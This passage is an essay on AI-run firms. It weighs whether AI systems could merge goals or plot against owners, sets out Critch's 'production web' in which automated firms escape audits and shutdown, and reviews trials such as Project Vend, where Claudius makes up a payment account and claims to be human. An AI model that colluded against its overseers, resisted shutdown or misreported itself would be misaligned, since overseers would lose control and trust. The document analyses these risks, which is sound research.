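AI systems in different firms, with different goals, might also find it easier to cooperate than people do. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with the choice two corporations face when they want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, they avoid some of those costs but make the principal-agent problem worse, because the new firm has more people to keep working toward its goals.

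Two AI systems might be able to merge without that drawback. Suppose that each has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the system values it. They could build a third system with the utility function

U = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

where w is the weight they agree to give A's goals. They would then hand over all their information and assets to it. Say that one plan for a port is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, while another is worth 4 to A and 7 to B. With equal weights, the new system values the first plan at 6 and the second at 5.5, so it chooses the first. B loses out on the port but should gain on other decisions that matter more to it. Dai points out that A and B need to check the new system only while they are building it, and suggests that a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

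The researcher Ege Erdil, who later helped develop Patel's essay, used this idea to answer Grace. In a conversation with Ronny Fernandez, Erdil argued that corporations are safe because they coordinate so badly, internally and with each other, that they don't really maximise profit. Erdil thought AI systems with different goals could coordinate far better by merging those goals, and compared this to a world of ten countries that coordinated perfectly, which would be pretty dangerous.

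Fernandez agreed that AI systems might well coordinate better than people but doubted that they could do it by proving to each other that they would keep a deal. A modern AI system is a huge neural network, and it may understand its own workings no better than a person understands their own brain, in which case it couldn't give such a proof. Erdil replied that the systems might not need one if they both handed everything to a successor they trusted and then ceased to exist. Fernandez answered that if they could build the successor only by machine learning, they would face the same alignment problem people face now. Erdil thought they might find the problem easier, since an AI system could know what process had produced it and repeat that process, which no human can do.

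Erdil and Fernandez didn't pursue the point, since neither thought it divided them much, but it affects how soon automated firms could merge their goals. If Erdil is right, AI systems could do this once they could reproduce their own training, but if Fernandez is right, they would first have to solve a problem that human researchers haven't.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted online in 2023, is more sceptical. It suggests that AI systems may not have explicit utility functions to merge, and that reading each other's code would be like people studying each other's brain scans to build trust. Similar training might give AI systems similar aims, but people resemble each other even more and still fail to cooperate. AI systems may also find it harder than people do to punish cheating, because a program that breaks an agreement, unlike a person with a body and an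 address, might copy itself elsewhere and carry on. One reply is that AI systems without explicit utility functions can still negotiate over what a successor should value and then build it together.

If merging did become easy, it would undermine one of Hanson's hopes. Hanson has argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace with each other under the same laws that protected people's property. In the later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objects that machines that could merge their goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai adds that an AI system that lets people shut it down probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Firms that insisted on an off switch could then be at a disadvantage. Ten automated firms whose AI systems had merged would also count as a single firm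 by Coase's definition.

### Coordination by degrees

The researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that some AI systems will eventually coordinate much better than people, but expects this ability to grow gradually. Power would then concentrate gradually too, and people could notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. Barnett also expects people to hand over control of the world when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do. Perfect coordination would come later, so people wouldn't have to solve that problem while they were still in charge.

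The collaboration tax fits this forecast fairly well. Among the models that Sun and colleagues tested, it fell steadily as capability rose, and even the best models still showed some of it. But their puzzles involved only two agents at a time. A gradual change might also be too fast for a regulator who needs two years to pass a rule. Critics of Barnett add that a slow start wouldn't stop sufficiently advanced systems from eventually acting as a single agent.

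A plot against the owners of automated firms would need secrecy as well as good coordination. One reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply compared the problem to a military coup. Soldiers have the weapons to overthrow most governments, but most soldiers don't want to, and many coups fail because the plotters can't rely on each other. Someone willing to betray the government may also betray fellow plotters. AI systems would have the same reason to distrust each other unless they could verify each other's intentions. People could also use other AI systems to watch them. The reader concluded that it was unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make the world safer.

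Rivals can take power from someone else without trusting each other, though. Spanish commanders in the Americas, for example, fought one another during their conquests. Automated firms that competed fiercely might likewise leave people with less and less control without agreeing on a plan.

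## The view that competition is the danger, whoever runs the firms

Hanson expected competition to keep AI-run firms tolerable, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks it could make them deadly. In Critch's account, the harm comes from many firms doing what they must to stay in business, without anyone plotting against humanity or any single firm becoming strong enough to rule it.

### The production web

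Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) includes a story about a "production web". It starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff, and it soon replaces some chief executives too. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads to companies in nearly every industry.

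The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than the rest and begin to trade mainly with each other. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, so the group can operate without outside firms. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

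Then human supervision fails. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts don't help much, because competition law is meant to prevent harm to consumers, who are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

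Critch also tells a faster version, in which the firms are programs that arrange deals by email and take a cut of the profits. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise call for regulation. In the second year, three of the programs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet among themselves to avoid a fight.

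### Why replacing one firm would change little

Critch calls what drives these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it carries on when someone interferes with one of the participants. It is agent-agnostic if the outcome doesn't depend much on which participant does which job. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group also gets there no matter who walks at the front and picks the route.

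In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch changes some details of the story to show how little they matter, and every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to relax their own rules or fall behind.

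Suppose there are ten steel companies, and the board of one insists that a person approve every contract. Approval takes a day, while the other nine answer in seconds. Builders who need steel that afternoon will buy it elsewhere, so the careful company must either shrink or drop its rule. A government could close the most reckless of the ten, but the others would take over its customers, and the steel industry would end up automated either way.

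Critch thinks it would help to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, but also wants to reduce the competitive pressure. Changing what all the companies do can be easier than changing what one does, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. If a rule made all ten steel companies wait a day, none would lose customers to the others, though they could lose customers to a new company abroad that the rule didn't cover.

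The production web story assumes that competition quickly hurts inefficient firms. One reader objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against firms that automate. A water company with a local monopoly could keep its human managers for decades, but a software company with much faster rivals probably couldn't.

### What happened to the shareholders?

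Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Critch's essay. A firm whose AI systems did what its shareholders wanted would automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other, but it would pay its profits to the shareholders or spend them on whatever they needed. If food and oxygen were running out, it would put as much effort into securing them as other firms put into securing electricity. Its AI chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading. Christiano argued that competition explains why firms produce so much, but that the proceeds would stop reaching people only if the AI systems were misaligned with their owners.

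Critch answered with an example in which an AI chief executive at first meets its board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. In Critch's view, the AI is following instructions, and the failure lies in the bargaining between the boards.

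Christiano replied that such a system is plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants, which is what alignment research is supposed to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned that a number very close to 1 is not 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. But this models a company well only if its small errors compound and nobody corrects them.

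They also disagreed about how strong the pressure would be. Christiano considered a world in which people on average save and invest 99% of their income, while one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on living well. If everyone earns the same return, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of G, that person's share of the world's wealth has been multiplied by

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

For an economy that has grown 10,000-fold, this is about 0.69, so the person has lost less than a third of their original share. Christiano's rough estimate was a half, so the exact figure strengthens the argument that the share of people who care about something other than growth would shrink very slowly.

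Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he was more worried about the early stages. In his example, two countries both want to preserve human values, but a group in one of them cares more about efficiency. That group's companies do well, and the other country copies them to keep up. The efficiency-minded groups in both countries then end up cooperating better with each other than the countries do. Christiano didn't see why the groups would cooperate better. He argued that an American manufacturer would do better by selling its methods to Chinese rivals than by giving them away, and that selling them would also benefit America.

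Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would intervene. A few countries hold most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies to prevent harms much less serious than human extinction. If the leaders of those countries had honest AI advisers, they would learn that unrestrained competition was about to kill them too. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures ending in human extinction at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

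At the end of the discussion, Christiano still thought that preserving human values would require little sacrifice unless alignment turned out to be hard, while Critch still expected coordination failures to make the sacrifice large. They disagreed partly because Christiano's savings example is about the resources needed to look after people, whereas Critch's board is worried about the delay from waiting for people to make decisions. That delay could be ruinous even if looking after people took few resources. But a board has to keep checking only if it can't trust the AI system to act well unsupervised. Christiano therefore seems right that the story needs some failure of alignment, though Critch also seems right that competition could lead firms to tolerate one.

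### An economy with nobody in it

Five years before Critch's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether an economy could stop serving human purposes altogether. *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother wants to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the profit serves these other purposes.

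Alexander then removes the people one group at a time. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each replacement could be a good business decision. Next, an automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, railways and robots, and official statistics would show healthy growth, but no people would benefit from it.

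Alexander doubts that this would happen on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to those companies, and even if many funds own each other, human investors should ultimately own the funds. Two companies could in principle form a closed loop, with one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to produce steel, but nobody has much reason to pay for such a loop.

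The more likely accident is gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine's output might have little to do with what the customer wants. If each step preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would remain after a hundred steps. Alexander gives a real example that may show such drift. People have considered spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, just to trade on price differences a little sooner.

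Regulation might not correct the drift. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to get rid of the company it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Keeping such companies safe would then depend on giving them good goals from the start, so Alexander's argument, like Christiano's, leads to the alignment problem. He doesn't expect this future, though, because he thinks a superintelligent system will emerge from a laboratory and change everything before anyone could build an economy of automated companies.

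### Institutions that need people

Alexander's battery company served human purposes partly because humans staffed it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every known society.

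In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore pay people to make things that people want, and the wages let people buy them. If AI systems did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers. Governments also depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

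Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace people with AI, even if no AI system seeks power, because AI systems can work without rest and firms can copy them. A company that insists on close human oversight could become too slow to survive. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, but face few such costs for AI.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence, and a growing share of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even though total output is higher than ever. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

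### Would the owners keep control?

In his response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but not that they would all lose power. Someone has to own the AI companies, and by default the owners will be human. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The result could be a few extremely rich people and many powerless ones. That would be terrible, but humanity as a whole would not be disempowered. Davidson guesses that humanity as a whole losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also points out that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

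Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Formal authority can also outlive real power. For example, the British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in taxes or spending. Kulveit expects governments and large companies to align their AI systems with the institution rather than with its nominal head, who often serves the institution more than he or she controls it. Davidson asked why those heads wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

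The example of the English kings may not help Kulveit much because, as another participant pointed out, they didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave up their powers partly because they knew what had happened to others. If AI systems took power in a similar way, it would look more like the violent takeovers that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to contrast with their scenario.

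The point about property is stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines whether laws could protect people from much more capable AI systems. Laws that work by making conflict damaging to the stronger side last only while that damage stays large compared with what the stronger side can produce. If a law still protected people after they had lost their leverage, either another AI system or a constraint built into the stronger one would have to enforce it. Owners in Davidson's scenario would therefore have to trust whatever was protecting their property.

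Davidson found one version of gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty companies build the most advanced AI systems. These systems aren't trying to seize power, but they don't fully share human goals. Companies gain an edge by using them, and people adopt beliefs that justify their use, such as that an AI system has as much right as anyone to spend resources on its own projects. Davidson thinks this situation would probably not last, because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on improving alignment.

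People might also resist. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into disaster without serious opposition. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in real societies people organise against technologies that threaten them. Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate resistance, but expected companies to use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and policy. That could weaken opposition without defeating it. Jedlička doesn't find resistance especially comforting, since the conflict could itself cause major disruption, perhaps before the most advanced AI systems exist.

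### Critics of business

Some people think the real problem is capitalism and that AI only makes it more obvious. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued this in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Elon Musk had warned that an AI system told to pick strawberries might end up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that technology start-ups already aim to behave this way, growing exponentially and destroying their competitors until they have a monopoly. In Chiang's view, people in Silicon Valley who imagine superintelligence are imagining capitalism without restraints.

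*Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes a 2021 interview in which Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." Two years later, he compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. In an extract in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he asks how to stop AI from helping corporations make people's lives worse.

Alexander answered the 2017 essay in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Stars run on nuclear fusion, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. Likewise, companies might resemble a dangerous AI system, and such a system would still be possible. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the comparison between companies and AI to dismiss the risk.

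Chiang's argument is more useful as a reply to Christiano. Like the AI henchmen described earlier, an AI system could serve a company's owners perfectly and still harm everyone else. Even the owners might not benefit. One reader of the debate between Critch and Christiano noted that a higher share price doesn't necessarily mean a better life for shareholders, since they also breathe the air their company pollutes.

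In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the sociologist Jerry Davis (2026) adapts Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything into paperclips, replacing the paperclips with shareholder value. He expects a company with no employees to work out the least that each worker will accept and the most that each customer will pay. It might offer less to a worker who was behind on the bills and charge a woman going into labour more for a ride to the hospital. Some American hospitals already fill shifts through apps on which nurses bid against each other, and one nurse described cutting her rate until it was well below a living wage.

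A company without employees may still use a lot of human labour. DoorDash, an American delivery company, has 23,700 employees and about eight million drivers who aren't employees. It needs drivers, but each one has little influence over it, because an app does the hiring and firing and another driver can take the next order. This complicates the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because needing human labour makes a firm treat people better mainly when those people are hard to replace or can jointly refuse to work.

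Davis doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Governments could give delivery drivers the rights of employees, limit the use of personal data to set prices, and require companies to have human owners and directors.

### Many firms or human staff?

This view suggests that 1,000 automated firms may be no safer than 10, so R(1,000, AI) could be as high as R(10, AI) or higher. A board with 999 rivals is under more pressure to stop checking on its AI chief executive than a board with nine, and a thousand boards would probably find it harder to agree to slow down. Critch also suspects that factories building more factories are more likely to appear when many firms compete than when one power is in charge. Customers would still gain from having more firms to choose from, as Hanson says, so having more firms could reduce ordinary harm without reducing the risk of extinction.

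Whether a firm needs human staff might matter more than whether it competes. Human-run firms compete too, and competition has led plenty of them to pollute rivers and endanger their workers. But a firm that needs workers also needs the food and air that keep them alive, whether it is one of ten giants or one of a thousand small firms. This limits the harm only loosely, since a firm can treat people very badly and still have enough workers. Having people in charge doesn't always help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries threaten each other with annihilation and a faulty warning system starts a war. The war kills everyone whether the system retaliates automatically or human operators carry out their orders.

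The 1,000 human-run firms might also not stay human-run. An example from a later debate about gradual disempowerment compares two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on staff. The first employs one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the second employs ten AI workers. If an AI worker does as much as a person, the second company gets ten workers' output and the first gets six, so investors will prefer the second. Another participant pointed out that food for everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output. A rich automated economy could therefore feed people very cheaply, but a company that gave them jobs would still be at a disadvantage. A law requiring human staff would have to cover every competing firm, including those abroad, or much of the work would go to firms it didn't cover.

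## How far a firm can run without people today

All three views assume that AI systems could run a company with few or no people. The most direct evidence of how close they are to doing so is a handful of small businesses that AI agents have managed since 2025, several of which have lost money.

### The office shop

The best-documented case is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's first month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, and put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the messaging service Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would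 go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius hadn't been told this.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had requested, and it refused requests for harmful substances. But the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought many and sold them at a loss. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then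 brought them back within days.

At one point Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out exactly what triggered this.

The shop did much better in its second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering, though it still had to ask a human before buying anything. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

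Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

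One of the most effective changes was giving Claudius a checklist. It had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates on the spot, so Anthropic told it to research both first. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. An automated firm may therefore need some of the procedures that make human-run firms slow, although software can complete a checklist faster than people can.

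The agents also came close to breaking the law without noticing, and each time a person caught the mistake. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which is well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

The improvement may be partly due to Anthropic's staff growing tired of pestering Claudius for deals. But when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their newsroom, they talked it into giving its stock away, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

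### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses that pay rent and employ people. Its founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market, and gave an AI agent named Luna a credit card and $100,000. Luna effectively acts as chief executive and chooses the products and prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the AI manager's voice after 13 days of trading, mentions growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club.

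Five months after an AI-run store opened in San Francisco, an SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. In the resulting article, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporter wrote that the store had $60,000 left and that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

How far Luna runs the shop is also debatable. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve its decisions. A clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. When Luna asks him to look for something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He still calls it a decent manager, and likes its flexibility when staff need time off. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI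 store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind it of the rules it had written.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also has an AI manager, an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona handled the setup competently. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily management, ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no record of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026),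 in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

By mid-May the café had taken $5,700, or more than $200 a day, and had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. By November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), so trade has probably fallen since the novelty wore off. On many days Mona's tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies charge, cost at least as much as the café took in.

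These losses don't prove that AI agents are bad managers. Many new cafés with human managers fail too, and Andon Labs has no human-run café with the same rent and location to compare with Mona's. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post, says high rents and wages make both businesses hard to run at a profit. Andon Labs has seen them improve with each better model and expects them to make money eventually. It also says that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine profitably. Andon Labs sells this kind of automation, so its forecast deserves some caution.

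The token bill is a more direct argument against automation, because low cost is a main reason to expect AI to replace managers. A larger business might spread the bill over many more sales.

### Online firms

An online business doesn't need anyone to stack shelves, so it should be easier to automate. In the Mixergy interview *This AI generates $689K*, Ben Cera describes Polsia, a company he runs with no employees. AI agents build the product, make the advertisements and handle customer support. Less than two months after its launch, Cera put its revenue at almost $800,000 a year. Polsia charges customers $50 a month to create and run an online business for them, and takes 20% of that business's revenue.

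About 1,300 subscribers would bring in $800,000 a year even if none of their businesses ever sold anything. The figure therefore shows people will pay for an AI-run company, but it is weak evidence of whether such companies make money. Polsia is close to the reverse of Andon Market, where AI makes many of the decisions and people do the physical work. Polsia's founder is a person, and AI does most of the work.

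Skyfall AI, the startup that planned to buy a small online business, wants its AI to oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while people gradually withdraw. Gil reports that the founders first tested it on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a theme-park management game. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would let other people hand their businesses to its agents through a platform called Pion, which has a waiting list. The agents can use email, phones and bank accounts. According to technews, Andon Labs concedes that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that someone must build strong automated monitoring first.

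### Freelance work

A firm also has to produce something that customers will pay for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measure how well AI agents can do this by giving them freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in 40. In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a new best score of 41.3%, or about two projects in five, at a high effort setting. In Anthropic's table, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, so a firm's choice of model could make a large difference.

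A firm that sold this work without checking it would still let down most of its clients. The index leaves out physical work by definition. It also leaves out sales, because a freelance project begins after someone has found the client, agreed a price and decided that the job is worth doing. A single project can't test whether an agent could manage staff or stick to a plan for several years. Claudius had most trouble with haggling customers and with remembering what it had decided the week before, and an agent could score 100% on the index while being bad at both.

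### Ten thousand agents

Large firms also need large teams. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, which is good evidence that AI teams of this size can do difficult work. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour.

The agents also had human managers. According to OpenAI, its staff had some groups try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others look for a case where it breaks down. A team of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium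 Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but under the mathematicians' direction. In a company, senior managers choose which projects to fund and move staff between them.

It is also unclear how much the teamwork added. To find out, someone would have to give 10,000 agents the same problem and stop them from talking to each other.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, including their work on other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. A giant firm, unlike a café, could easily afford that for one important decision.

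### Why a strategy is harder to check

Once the agents had a proof, it took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. A business strategy can't be checked this way, because its results depend on what customers and rivals do next.

Even a simple pricing decision can take years to test. Suppose a café wants to know whether a new price list raises its daily profit by $10, and that daily profit varies at random with a standard deviation of $100. The number of days for which it must try each price list is roughly

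n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (100 / 10)² ≈ 1,570

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Testing both lists would take the café more than eight years, but a chain of 1,000 similar cafés could finish in just over three days if their profits varied independently.

Size doesn't help with a decision a firm makes only once, such as whether to buy its main rival. The firm never finds out what would have happened otherwise, and good early results may mislead it. For example, a shop that stops servicing its fridges will look more profitable until one breaks down.

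### What exists in late 2026

| Who decides and who does the work | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, and AI does most of the work | In use | Polsia, by its founder's account |
| AI makes daily decisions, and people do the physical work and can overrule it | On trial, with profits so far only from vending machines | Project Vend, Andon Market, the Stockholm café |
| AI does both in a small online business | Early trials and plans | Polsia's customers, Pion, Skyfall AI |
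| AI runs a large company without human managers | Hypothetical | Patel's firm with a single AI chief executive |
| Many such companies trade beyond human control | Hypothetical | Critch's production web |

Nobody has yet observed an economy of automated firms, with either the 10 or the 1,000 firms in the earlier comparison. The trials are also a poor guide to the dangers that Critch and Miles describe, because those dangers come from highly competent firms, while the trials included basic mistakes such as Mona buying eggs for a café with no stove.

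The first large automated firm may grow out of an established software company rather than a café. Such a company already has customers, money for computing and staff who can correct an agent's mistakes, and it could automate one department at a time. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is probably a better sign of how soon that could happen than Andon Market's revenue.

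## Whether automation makes firms fewer and more powerful

If an automated firm could do all its suppliers' work more cheaply than they can, it might replace them all. But it might also find other automated firms so easy to deal with that it bought nearly everything it needed from them. Human-run firms face the same choice between making and buying, and economists have long used it to explain why some firms are bigger than others.

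### Where a firm stops growing

Giving an order is often cheaper than negotiating a contract, so Coase asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. His main answer was that organising work gets harder as a firm grows, because managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task internally would cost as much as paying someone else to do it.

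Suppose a hotel chain spends $40 a day managing its own laundry. Washing the sheets would cost the same at an outside laundry, but the chain would have to spend $50 a day haggling and checking for missing sheets, so it does its own washing. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of managing the laundry to $20. The chain will keep its laundry if AI also cuts the cost of dealing with an outside one to $25, but will close it if that cost falls to $10.

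Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which of the two costs it reduced more. So AI making management cheaper isn't enough to show that firms will grow.

### What gets lost between managers

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms can't grow without limit because some of what the people at the top want gets lost at each layer of management. He compared this to an experiment in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

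Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate Williamson's model. If each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what a superior intends, and there are L layers of management above the workers, the fraction that survives is

A = α^L

Suppose each manager has ten subordinates. A firm with 100,000 workers then needs five layers of management: 10,000 supervisors, 1,000 managers above them, then 100, then 10, and a chief executive. If each layer passes on 90% of what it receives, 59% (0.9⁵) of what the chief executive intended reaches the workers. If each layer passes on 99%, 95% reaches them.

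Each new layer lets the firm employ ten times as many workers, but at 90% it gets only nine times as much useful work. It also has to pay another set of managers, and in Williamson's model pay rises with each level. Eventually a new layer costs more than it brings in, but at 99% the firm can grow much larger before that happens.

Automation could also reduce the number of layers by letting each manager supervise more subordinates. The table shows what this would do in a firm with 100,000 workers.

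| Subordinates per manager | Layers of management | Intentions that survive at 90% per layer | At 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 81% | 98% |

A person with 1,000 subordinates could speak to very few of them, so the share conveyed at each layer would fall far below 90%. An AI manager might not have this problem if it could run as many copies of itself as it needed.

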